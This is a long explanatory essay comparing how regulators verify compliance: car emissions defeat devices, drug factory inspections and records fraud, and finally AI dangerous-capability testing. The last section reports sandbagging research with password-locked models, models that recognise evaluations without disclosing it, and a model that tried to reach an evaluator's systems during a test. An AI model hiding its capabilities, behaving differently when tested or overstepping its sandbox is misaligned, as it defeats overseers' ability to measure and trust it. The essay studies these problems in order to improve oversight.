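American regulators required manufacturers to pass the exhaust test and to describe how their cars' emission controls worked. Many legitimate features adjust those controls in response to temperature, speed or other conditions, and the rules call each one an auxiliary emission control device. Manufacturers applying for a certificate had to list every such device and explain why it was not a defeat device. This process check, carried out through documents, directly covered the kind of software that Volkswagen was using.

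Volkswagen left that software off the list. EPA could review the justification for any listed device, but it had no independent record that would show which ones were missing. Finding an unlisted device by searching the software would have been hard, since an expensive modern car can contain 100 million lines of code. The name of the test-detecting function would not have revealed its purpose either. In the technical documentation that Contag and colleagues studied, it is called the "acoustic condition", as if it concerned engine noise.

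The disclosure duty became more useful once EPA knew from road tests where to look. The agency widened its testing after the Volkswagen affair and found at least eight such devices in Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles. In January 2017 it accused the company of leaving them out of its applications for about 104,000 vehicles. The omissions were violations in themselves, so EPA could act on them while it was still investigating whether the features were defeat devices.

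Europe banned defeat devices but had no comparable disclosure rule for cars until 2016. Once manufacturers had to explain their software, many defended features that reduced NOx control in cool or hot weather by arguing that full control would damage the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that one such feature, which allowed full control only between 15°C and 33°C, was a prohibited defeat device unless strict conditions applied. The court reasoned that much of Europe is often colder than 15°C. Both sides in such a case can agree on what the software does and still disagree on whether it is legal.

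### The truck engines of 1998

EPA had dealt with a very similar case in the 1990s. Heavy-duty diesel engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2015). The engines passed, but after some time on the open road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel settings to improve responsiveness and economy, which raised emissions.

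The leading manufacturers settled in 1998 and agreed to pay $83 million, then the largest sum EPA had collected in an enforcement action. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess NOx emissions at more than a million tons. By one estimate they cite, this was equivalent to adding 65 million cars to the country's roads each year and may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

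Whether the engine makers had cheated was more disputed than in Volkswagen's case. Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2004), in *Regulating by Litigation*, argue that EPA used the lawsuit as a form of regulation, to get immediate cuts in NOx that it had not managed to get by writing a rule, and so escaped the usual political and judicial checks. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms*, a reply to a later book on the same theme, defends the case as ordinary enforcement of existing law. Whether the engine makers cheated depends largely on what the law required. If it required only that an engine pass the test, the engines complied. The ban on defeat devices suggests that the law required more, since the ban would be pointless if passing the test were enough.

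The engine makers' settlement with EPA changed how the agency checks trucks. It led to limits on emissions from trucks in actual use, according to Kappanna (2015) in *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software*. EPA continued to certify cars in the laboratory, so Volkswagen could use much the same trick a decade later. In *Current state of NOx emissions from in-use heavy-duty diesel vehicles*, the ICCT judged the truck test inadequate too, especially for driving at low speed.

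In 2023 EPA adopted stricter truck standards, due to start with the 2027 model year, but in July 2026 it proposed to amend them. NRDC's *Coalition comments on EPA's proposed repeal of heavy-duty truck pollution standards* (2026) argues that the changes would undo much of the intended NOx reduction. In comments published by the California Attorney General (2026), a group of states also objected and disputed EPA's reasons for altering the test procedures.

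### Finding defeat devices in the software

In 2017, Contag and colleagues showed that outsiders could find a defeat device in a car by analysing its engine software, without driving the car or asking the manufacturer. They collected copies of the software from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from hobbyists who modify their cars. Their program, CurveDiff, looked for places where the code compared distance and time with a pair of stored curves, then checked whether the curves matched a known test cycle.

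The program successfully analysed 924 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. In 333 of these, at least one of the curves was active. In 247, the researchers also confirmed that detecting a test changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas. An analysis took less than two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than a dynamometer test.

This kind of check falls between process-based and output-based verification, because it examines the finished product by reading it rather than running it. Its great advantage is that software cannot evade it by changing its behaviour during a test. The method works only if the analyst knows roughly what to look for. The researchers studied the engine software of a Fiat 500X by hand and found a simpler device, which used a timer to reduce emission control after the length of a typical test. CurveDiff would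 have missed this device because it involved no curves.

The study also suggests that inspecting the carmaker alone might not have been enough. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, wrote the code for both defeat devices, and that Volkswagen and Fiat enabled it by entering their own settings.

### Unannounced tests and tests on the road

EPA first responded by making its tests less predictable. On September 25, 2015, it told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions drivers could reasonably expect to meet, without saying which it would choose. CARB announced stricter testing of diesels the same day. Within six weeks, the new tests had produced evidence of defeat devices in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre engines, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*. Volkswagen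 then admitted that all its American diesels of that size had contained a defeat device since 2009.

The European Union instead made a road test part of type approval, starting with new types of car in September 2017. The car carries a portable analyser on a trip of 90 to 120 minutes on urban, rural and motorway roads. Ordinary traffic makes each trip different, so stored curves are of little use for detecting the test. The road limit is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor, which allows for measurement error in the portable equipment and, at first, also gave manufacturers time to adapt. For diesel cars the laboratory limit is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre.

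| In force for all new cars from | Conformity factor | Road limit for diesels |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2021 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the early factors, arguing that these raised the legal limit without the legislature's consent. The cities won in 2018, but a higher court overturned the judgment in 2022 because they had no standing to sue.

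Diesel NOx emissions fell sharply after the road test was introduced. Before then, ICCT (2014) compared 15 of the latest diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km, and found that they emitted an average of about 560 mg/km on the road, seven times the European laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. Diesels that had passed the new test generally averaged below 100 mg/km on the road. The same laboratory limit applied to both groups, so a tighter limit cannot explain the difference. Publicity and the fear of prosecution probably contributed, but the new test is the most obvious cause.

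A manufacturer can still design for the conditions of the road test, as it once did for the laboratory, because a trip counts only within known ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style. The United States has not adopted an equivalent requirement for approving cars. According to ICCT (2020), nobody could rule out undiscovered defeat devices there without more real-world data.

### Checks after approval

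A car model that passes when new may pollute more a few years later, or the cars sold may differ from the sample that the laboratory tested. European authorities therefore also have to test cars already in use, up to five years old or 100,000 km, and since 2019 independent laboratories have been able to run such tests. A separate market surveillance law, in effect since September 2020, requires each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registered the year before, and at least a fifth of these checks must cover emissions. The European Commission can also test cars itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. These powers reduced the EU's dependence on national authorities, which had been reluctant to act against their own car industries.

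As part of Volkswagen's American settlements, Larry Thompson, a former US deputy attorney general, monitored the company for three years from 2017. The company had to separate the staff who certified cars from those who developed them, set up a way for employees to report wrongdoing, and have some of its cars tested on the road. In September 2020 Thompson certified that Volkswagen's compliance programme was reasonably designed to prevent and detect further violations. The certificate concerned the company's organisation, and the road tests were a useful check on whether the reorganisation had affected its cars.

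Euro 7, the newest set of European rules, requires each car to have an on-board monitoring system that estimates its emissions as it drives, warns the driver if they are too high, and stores data that authorities can read. Regulators could in principle use this data to learn about emissions on every journey instead of a few test drives. The rules keep the NOx limits the same, and they have applied to new types of car since November 29, 2026 and will apply to all new cars a year later.

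However, the manufacturer supplies the sensors and the software that interprets their readings. A company willing to falsify the engine's behaviour could also try to falsify those readings, so authorities will still need to compare some cars' records with measurements from their own instruments. Even without falsification, the records can miss emissions, because NOx sensors do not work until they have warmed up and the first minutes of a cold drive are among the dirtiest.

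### Coglianese and Nash on rules that depend on a test

An emission limit is a performance-based rule, so carmakers can choose how to meet it. In *The Law of the Test* (2017), a study of the truck engine case, Coglianese and Nash argue that this freedom has a drawback its supporters rarely mention. A regulator can observe performance only on a test, and the firm's incentive is to pass that test. The firm can use its freedom to invent a cheaper way of cutting pollution, or to invent a way of passing the test without cutting pollution. A rule that prescribed a particular filter would give it less freedom to do either.

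Tests can fail even when firms don't cheat. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese distinguishes fraud from "teaching to the test", in which a firm breaks no rule but meets the wording of a standard at the expense of its purpose. A carmaker may be doing this if it tunes an engine to run clean at the speeds in the official cycle and lets it run dirty at others. A test can also leave out something important. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, and some left the caps off, which put children at greater risk.

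Coglianese and Nash want regulators to work out in advance how firms might respond to a test, and to keep looking for evasion after it is in place. They do not conclude that regulators should abandon performance rules. The European road test supports their case for better tests, since NOx fell while the limit stayed the same. But the search for evasion could continue indefinitely, and someone has to pay for it. In Volkswagen's case, the funding came from a non-profit group that was not looking for fraud.

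Coglianese accepts that firms can game any type of rule, although he thinks performance rules may make gaming more likely. Volkswagen's conduct supports the first point. The company evaded the emission limit by programming its cars, and it evaded the disclosure rule by leaving a line off a form, which took much less engineering.

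## Medicines: inspecting factories and their records

A drug that goes straight into the blood must be sterile, meaning free of living microbes, but testing the finished product cannot establish that it is. In a sterility test, technicians take units from a batch, often 20, put the contents into a liquid in which microbes thrive, and wait 14 days to see whether anything grows. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, the test has only about an 18% chance of detecting it, according to the sampling formula used for food. FDA calculates in its 2004 guidance on sterile drugs that a batch of 10,000 units with a 0.1% contamination rate has a 98% chance of passing.

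Even if every unit in a batch tested clean, the batch might not be sterile, because some microbes may not grow in the test liquid, according to BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022). USP's *Sterility Tests*, the official American method, warns that the test is not by itself designed to ensure that a batch is sterile. Manufacturers ensure sterility mainly by proving that their sterilising process works.

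### The Devonport deaths

On April 6, 1971, the British company Evans Medical sterilised about 660 bottles of dextrose, a sugar solution for hospital drips, at its factory in Speke. It used an autoclave, a chamber that kills microbes with pressurised steam. Pennington, in *Bacillus cereus*, explains that the lower trays did not get hot enough. The company checked the batch, but according to the Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport incident 50 years on*, it took its samples only from the top of the autoclave, where the bottles were sterile.

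Bacteria multiplied in the other bottles. Meers, Calder and colleagues (1973), in *Intravenous infusion of contaminated dextrose solution*, grew some of the same organisms in dextrose to about ten million per millilitre in three weeks. Between February 29 and March 2, 1972, five patients who had received the fluid died at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth.

Inspectors quickly found the probable cause once they examined the process. The health minister made a statement about the deaths on a Tuesday. By the next morning, his inspectors had reported from Speke that a sterilisation fault could explain the contamination and might have affected other batches, according to Hansard (1972), the record of the British Parliament.

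Evans Medical missed the fault because it sampled from the wrong place, not because the usual sterility test covers few bottles. An MP told Parliament that July that investigators had traced 155 of the bottles and found a third of them contaminated. If the whole batch had the same rate, a random sample of 20 bottles would have missed the contamination only about three times in 10,000.

The Clothier Committee's *Report of the Committee appointed to inquire into the circumstances* (1972) blamed human failings at the company, from carelessness to poor management. Patel and Chotai (2011), in *Documentation and Records*, list inadequate maintenance, poor understanding of the autoclave, and a change in how operators ran it that they passed on only by word of mouth. They say the incident led to requirements for manufacturers to prove that their equipment works, and to an explicit legal right for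 the authorities to inspect. The minister, Keith Joseph, warned that "no pattern of inspection will guarantee the country against occasional incidents" (Hansard).

Ordinary process records can miss faults too. *Use of spore strips for monitoring the sterilization of bottled fluids* describes a 1970s trial that used bacterial spores to check sterilising cycles over 14 months. The trial found faults in 3.3% of the cycles, in five separate episodes, all of which the routine sterility tests and physical measurements had missed. The tester puts the spores there and checks whether any survive, so a spore test, like the enzyme test for pasteurised milk, does not involve searching for a rare defect.

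### One batch under Good Manufacturing Practice

Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) is the set of rules on how companies must make medicines and document their production. The main American rules are parts 210 and 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under US law, a medicine made in breach of GMP is "adulterated" even if the medicine itself has no detectable fault. FDA can therefore act on a fault in the factory alone. USDA, by contrast, could show that Supreme Beef's meat was contaminated but not that its plant was at fault.

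A company that wanted to make 5,000 bottles of dextrose today would first have to validate its process by gathering evidence that it reliably produces what it should. FDA's 2011 guidance on process validation sets out three stages. First, the company designs the process, for example by choosing a sterilising temperature and time. It then qualifies the process by checking the equipment and making full-scale batches under closer scrutiny than usual. For an autoclave, engineers would put temperature probes throughout the load and spores in the places that heat most slowly, such as the bottom tray at Speke. In the last stage, staff watch the data from each batch for signs of drift for as long as the company makes the product. The guidance sets no minimum number of trial batches, so the company has to justify the number it chooses.

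Operators then make the batch by following a batch record, a copy of the approved instructions with spaces for what they did, when, and who did it. They must fill it in as they work, and the autoclave's temperature chart goes into the same file. If a probe in the bottom tray reads two degrees low for three minutes, they must record the deviation, even if they think the probe is faulty.

The quality unit, a group of employees with authority to approve or reject the product, must investigate any unexplained discrepancy. It must also consider other batches that may have the same fault, including any already on sale. If the cause is a worn steam valve, last week's bottles may be unsafe too. If the unit cannot show that the bottom tray got enough heat, it should not release the batch.

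The laboratory tests samples from each batch for identity, strength and sterility. The quality unit then reviews all the production and laboratory records before releasing the batch. A batch that passes its sterility test can still be rejected if its temperature records show a problem. For products sterilised in their final containers, European rules allow "parametric release": a company with a fully validated process can release batches based on the process data, without waiting for a sterility test.

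After releasing a batch, the company generally keeps enough samples to run most of the required tests twice, and stores them until a year after the batch's expiry date. If a hospital complains, the company or FDA can test these samples, which never left the factory, to tell whether the fault arose in manufacturing or in transit. The company must also review its records at least once a year to see whether the process or the product's specifications need to change.

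Inspecting a factory and its records works only if inspectors know how the process determines the product. Microbiologists know how long a given temperature takes to kill the hardiest spores, so a temperature chart is strong evidence of sterility. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of how training determines a model's safety, so even a perfect record of a training run would show what the developer did, but not that the resulting model was safe.

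### Tracing a result back to the raw data

The quality unit works for the manufacturer, so the FDA sends its own inspectors to check the unit's work. The inspectors cannot read every record, so they usually choose some results and trace them back to the original measurements.

A certificate might report that the dextrose bottles contain 99.6% of the labelled dose. The inspector asks for the laboratory notebook behind that figure, the printout from the balance that weighed the sample, and the file from the chromatograph, an instrument that separates a mixture into its components and draws a peak for each one. The area under a peak shows how much of the substance is present. The inspector can recalculate the result from the peaks and check that the recorded times are plausible, for example that the sample was weighed before it was tested.

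The most revealing record is often the audit trail, an automatic log of who created, changed or deleted each file, and when. FDA's rules on electronic records require one. An inspector can use it to look for tests missing from the official file. In November 2013, FDA inspected a plant in Gujarat owned by the Indian company Sun Pharma and found that workers were running "trial" analyses of drug samples. As RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, explains, a laboratory can use such trials to retest a sample unofficially until it passes, and only then run the official test. FDA had proof that an employee had deleted the raw data from at least one trial. An AI developer could similarly mislead people by running a safety evaluation several times and publishing only the best result.

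"Data integrity" is the industry's term for records that are complete, accurate and made at the time of the work. Under GMP, staff may correct an entry, but they have to sign and date the correction and leave the original legible. A laboratory must also keep complete data from all its tests, including the failures. According to *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2018) by Rx-360, a drug supply chain group, 15 of the 19 warning letters FDA sent in 2015 after inspecting foreign drug plants cited data integrity problems, and ten of those 15 went to India. The group attributes India's share partly to where FDA was inspecting.

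A laboratory manager who has the administrator's password may be able to switch off the audit trail or change the computer's clock. Cryptographic logs can reduce this weakness.

### Ranbaxy's falsified tests

Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug company, sold generic medicines in the United States using test data that it had falsified. Drug companies are commonly required to run stability tests, in which they store samples of a drug and test them at set intervals over months or years to find out how long it lasts. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary admitted that some of these tests had taken place weeks or months after the dates it had reported to the FDA. Staff had tested some samples on the same day or within a few days of each other instead of months apart.

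Routine inspection did not uncover the fraud. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at Ranbaxy, helped gather evidence of it for an internal review in 2004, resigned, and reported it to the FDA in 2005. The FDA blocked imports from two of the company's plants in 2008. Even with Thakur's help, the case took eight years, ending in May 2013 when a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and the company agreed to pay $500 million in all.

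Part of the difficulty was that foreign plants knew when inspectors were coming. An official from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in testimony reported by RAPS that inspections of American plants are normally unannounced, but a foreign plant may get up to 12 weeks' notice. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) cites practical reasons for FDA to give notice: visas, translators, staff safety, the high cost of a wasted trip, and the need to have the right people and records available.

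### Inspections without notice

Eban (2019), a journalist who drew on thousands of internal FDA documents, reports that the agency tried short-notice and unannounced inspections in India. Altaf Lal, the head of its India office, had learned that some companies were using advance notice of inspections to create false records. The companies also arranged the inspectors' local travel, and hotel staff passed on the inspectors' itineraries.

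The first unannounced visit under Lal's programme was to a Ranbaxy plant in January 2014. FDA moved the inspection from Monday to Sunday because it feared a leak. In the quality laboratory, the inspectors found dozens of workers backdating forms for the visit they expected the next day. They also found a notebook listing the documents the workers still had to forge. Another company's plant had perfect paperwork for sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

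Under the programme, the share of inspections that ended in FDA's most serious finding, "Official Action Indicated", rose by almost 60%. This increase doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, because FDA had also stopped companies from making the travel arrangements, and inspectors who had just seen the Ranbaxy laboratory may have searched harder elsewhere. The agency ended the programme in July 2015 without explaining why and went back to giving notice.

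GAO later found that inspectors recorded similar levels of deficiencies at American and foreign plants between the 2018 and 2020 fiscal years, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Evaluating FDA's Foreign Mfg Inspections*. But if foreign plants used their advance notice of inspections to hide or fix problems, they would have been worse than the American ones on an ordinary day.

FDA began a second pilot in India in March 2022 and extended it to China in July 2023. This time it planned a statistically controlled comparison of announced and unannounced inspections, as Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* describes. NSF's *US FDA* (2025) gives the numbers up to May 2024:

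| Country | Pilot inspections | Unannounced | Share unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 114 | 94 | 82% |
| China | 28 | 16 | 57% |

Even a controlled comparison would have to allow for differences between inspectors. In June 2024, leaders of a House of Representatives committee wrote to FDA about "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in India and China, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. If some inspectors find serious problems far more often than others, the choice of inspector could affect the outcome as much as whether the inspection was announced.

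On May 6, 2025, before finishing the study, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food, medicines and other medical products for Americans. In October 2025 Sweeney said the pilot was about 61% complete, with the evaluation still in progress, and listed staffing, logistics and cost as the main obstacles. FDA still made more unannounced drug inspections in China and India in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

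Staffing limits how far the expansion can go. In October 2025, Sweeney's office had 210 investigators, 20 of them on a team dedicated to foreign drug plants, plus some staff based in India and China. RAPS reported that FDA's catalogue lists 4,619 drug manufacturing sites, about 2,700 of them abroad. Sweeney has acknowledged that FDA cannot routinely visit every plant every two years, because it prioritizes those it considers riskier.

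FDA can also ask for records by post or email, but this gives a company time to prepare and a chance to refuse. The agency has sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of drug ingredients for refusing, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*.

Nobody has yet shown how much unannounced inspections improve the medicines that patients take. Researchers quoted by the Kelley School of Business, who studied side effects linked to generic drugs made in India, recommend that FDA make all its inspections unannounced, but their research compared where companies made the drugs, not how FDA inspected the factories. There is much stronger evidence that unannounced inspections expose falsified records, because inspectors at Ranbaxy caught people falsifying them.

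### Valsartan and an unforeseen impurity

In July 2018, regulators learned that valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The contaminated ingredient came from Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese supplier to manufacturers around the world. Huahai had changed its process years earlier to get more valsartan from its raw materials. The new process used a solvent that could break down into dimethylamine. At a later step, the company added sodium nitrite to destroy a leftover reagent, and under acidic conditions the nitrite could react with the dimethylamine to form NDMA.

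FDA had inspected the plant while this was going on. An unannounced visit would not necessarily have helped, because Huahai was making the drug by a process it had disclosed, and its batches met the official specification, which included no test for NDMA. FDA admitted that before the discovery, neither regulators nor the industry had fully understood how the chemical could form in this process. GMP, like a HACCP plan, controls only the hazards that someone has identified.

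Huahai could still have caught the problem. GMP requires a company to assess how a process change might affect the product, and FDA later criticised Huahai's assessment as inadequate. The agency also pointed to old laboratory charts with an unidentified peak roughly where NDMA would appear. The evidence had been in the company's records for years, but the investigation began only in 2018, after a customer asked about an unknown peak.

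The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected valsartan every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them over their lifetimes. Doctors would have had almost no chance of noticing such a small effect in their patients. Regulators have since required manufacturers to review their products for chemicals of this type, called nitrosamines, and test any products that might contain them.

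### Adulterated heparin

Product tests failed in a different way with heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Manufacturers extract it from pig intestines, and much of the world's supply starts in small Chinese workshops. In January 2008, a children's hospital in Missouri reported sudden allergic reactions among its dialysis patients. The FDA later received reports of 81 deaths among heparin patients with allergic reactions or low blood pressure, though it could not establish that the drug had caused each one.

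The heparin had passed the official tests. Someone in the supply chain had apparently mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a much cheaper substance that also slows clotting. The standard potency test measured the effect on clotting, so it could not distinguish the adulterant from heparin, just as the protein test for Chinese milk could not detect melamine. Scientists identified the adulterant within weeks using nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure, and the FDA and USP added more specific tests.

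The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient, because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name. An inspection might have revealed poor control over suppliers, but probably not the adulteration, which seems to have happened before the raw heparin reached the plant.

### Ranitidine and the dispute over Valisure's tests

In September 2019, Valisure, an American online pharmacy with its own laboratory, told FDA that it had found NDMA in ranitidine, the heartburn drug best known as Zantac. Inspectors had not flagged the problem. Valisure reported more than three million nanograms in a single tablet, while the acceptable limit was 96 nanograms a day.

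FDA disputed the number. Valisure had followed a standard method that heated the samples to 130°C, a temperature at which ranitidine forms NDMA, so the test had created most of the NDMA it measured. FDA's laboratory used a cooler method and found far less, but some of the tablets still exceeded the limit. Further testing showed that NDMA built up in ranitidine during storage, especially in warm conditions. In April 2020 FDA asked companies to take all ranitidine off the American market.

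Valisure had also argued that ranitidine could form NDMA in the stomach. FDA tested this on 18 healthy volunteers and found no more NDMA in their urine after they took ranitidine than after a placebo. Valisure was right that ranitidine was unstable and that some tablets on sale contained too much NDMA, but badly wrong about the amount. Inspectors could have visited every ranitidine plant without finding a broken rule, because the NDMA came from the ranitidine molecule itself and much of it formed after the tablets had left the factory.

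FDA inspects factories but tests only a small number of medicines each year. In Fuqua School of Business' *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, the researcher Ridley calls for more testing, but exaggerates in saying that FDA does not test drugs. The US Department of Defense and some private health providers now use independent laboratories to help them choose suppliers. These buyers need to check a laboratory's methods as well as its results, because Valisure's heated test would have found NDMA in even the purest ranitidine.

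## Testing an AI model's outputs, and how a dangerous capability can go unseen

Developers and governments test whether a model could help cause serious harm by giving it tasks that only a dangerous model could complete. Researchers call this a dangerous-capability evaluation, and companies often use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published the results of its hardest hacking test so far.

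### From threat model to threshold

An evaluation starts with a threat model, a description of who might use the AI to do what harm, and how. AISI wanted to know whether a model could break into a well-defended company network with no human help. Short puzzles cannot test this, because a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can do each step may still fail to carry out the whole sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. An attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026.

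The harder range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find, so a model had to discover its own way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

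The testers then have to draw out the best that the model can do, which is called elicitation. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, since a model that refuses to attack would look like one that cannot. Results also depend on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, the model is allowed to use. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate of how quickly hacking ability was growing, based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With a larger limit, the same models might complete longer tasks.

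Scoring can be as simple as counting the runs in which the model took over the network. Constantin gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Finally, someone has to compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity in words, and no score on a cyber range corresponds exactly to that definition. A model can reach the level by exploiting unknown flaws, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI judged that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, but Zero Energy is a single simulated network.

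Different tests of the same model can give different impressions of how dangerous it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation that included attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of those rated "Elite". Someone who saw only the Elite result might think the model fairly harmless, even though it succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy.

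### What a success and a failure each show

If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has shown that it can do so, provided that the success is genuine, but models sometimes cheat. In one AISI evaluation, a setup mistake made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but warns that the monitor may miss some cases.

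A success also proves the ability only under the test's conditions. Nobody was defending Zero Energy while the models attacked it, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards used in the public products.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. If a model succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. A model can therefore have a capability and still fail every test, just as every packet sampled from a contaminated batch of food can test clean. After ten failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 26%. Twelve successes in a row are much more informative, because they put the true rate above about 78% with the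 same confidence.

A low success rate may still be dangerous. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts will fail ten test runs in a row about 60% of the time. A criminal who runs it 60 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. Those 60 runs would cost about $10,000 at $168 each, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Running a test more times only reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability through bad luck. A model with that capability may still not show it in thousands of runs if the testers elicit it poorly, or if the model holds back or detects that it is being tested. The company may also release a different version from the one tested.

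### Weak elicitation

Testers can underestimate a model by wording the task badly, giving it poor tools or stopping too soon. In the Zero Energy results, GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours, so testers who stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of its successes as failures.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that ordinary test scores can understate what a model can do even when the model is not hiding anything. When they trained some honest models on a single correct answer to a test question, the models' scores rose. One example could hardly have taught a model much science or programming, so it more likely helped the model use what it had already learned.

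A company has little reason to search hard for an ability that would force it to delay a release, and a low score doesn't show how hard the testers tried. To judge their effort, an outsider needs to know which prompts, tools and budgets they used, and whether a different team could get better results from the same model.

### Sandbagging and the auditing games

A model might sandbag because it learned in training that a low score serves some goal, or because its developer tried to remove dangerous knowledge but only hid it. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fool evaluators. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic organised a contest between two teams to see whether testers would notice sandbagging.

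The red team prepared five models, all based on models with public weights. It trained two of them, code-named Cedar and Oak, to perform below their ability unless the input contained a password. The password let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages while reasoning, to mislead the testers.

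A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first round, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple programs that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. In the second round, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 correct answers. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

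| Model | Actual behaviour | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first round and two in the second, which is worse than coin tosses would do on average. After the first round, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

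Training the models worked much better than reading their answers. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that test. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, and the researchers confirmed that result only afterwards. Training on answers from a different test did not work. The scores of honest models sometimes rose too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

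That ambiguity may not matter for a capability claim, because the tester can compare the higher score with the danger threshold whatever the reason for the lower one. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model or its developer was being deceptive.

Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. They studied only ten models, including five in a practice game, and used tasks with clear right answers. Testers may also struggle to supply a correct answer for a dangerous task that no expert has yet completed. GPT-6 Astra, which can sandbag unnoticed when told to evade monitoring, is far more capable than any model in the contest.

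Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report's safety argument begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its list of limitations includes the possibility that those capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

### Evaluation awareness

Unlike Volkswagen's cars, a language model can learn during ordinary training to recognise tests, because test questions often look artificial. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. Their probes could separate test prompts from prompts from real use, which suggests that the model represents the difference. The probes also correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests.

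Newer models recognise tests more often but mention it less. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on the model's written reasoning would therefore have missed nearly all of this awareness.

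AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases in one test, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is true or behaving differently because of it.

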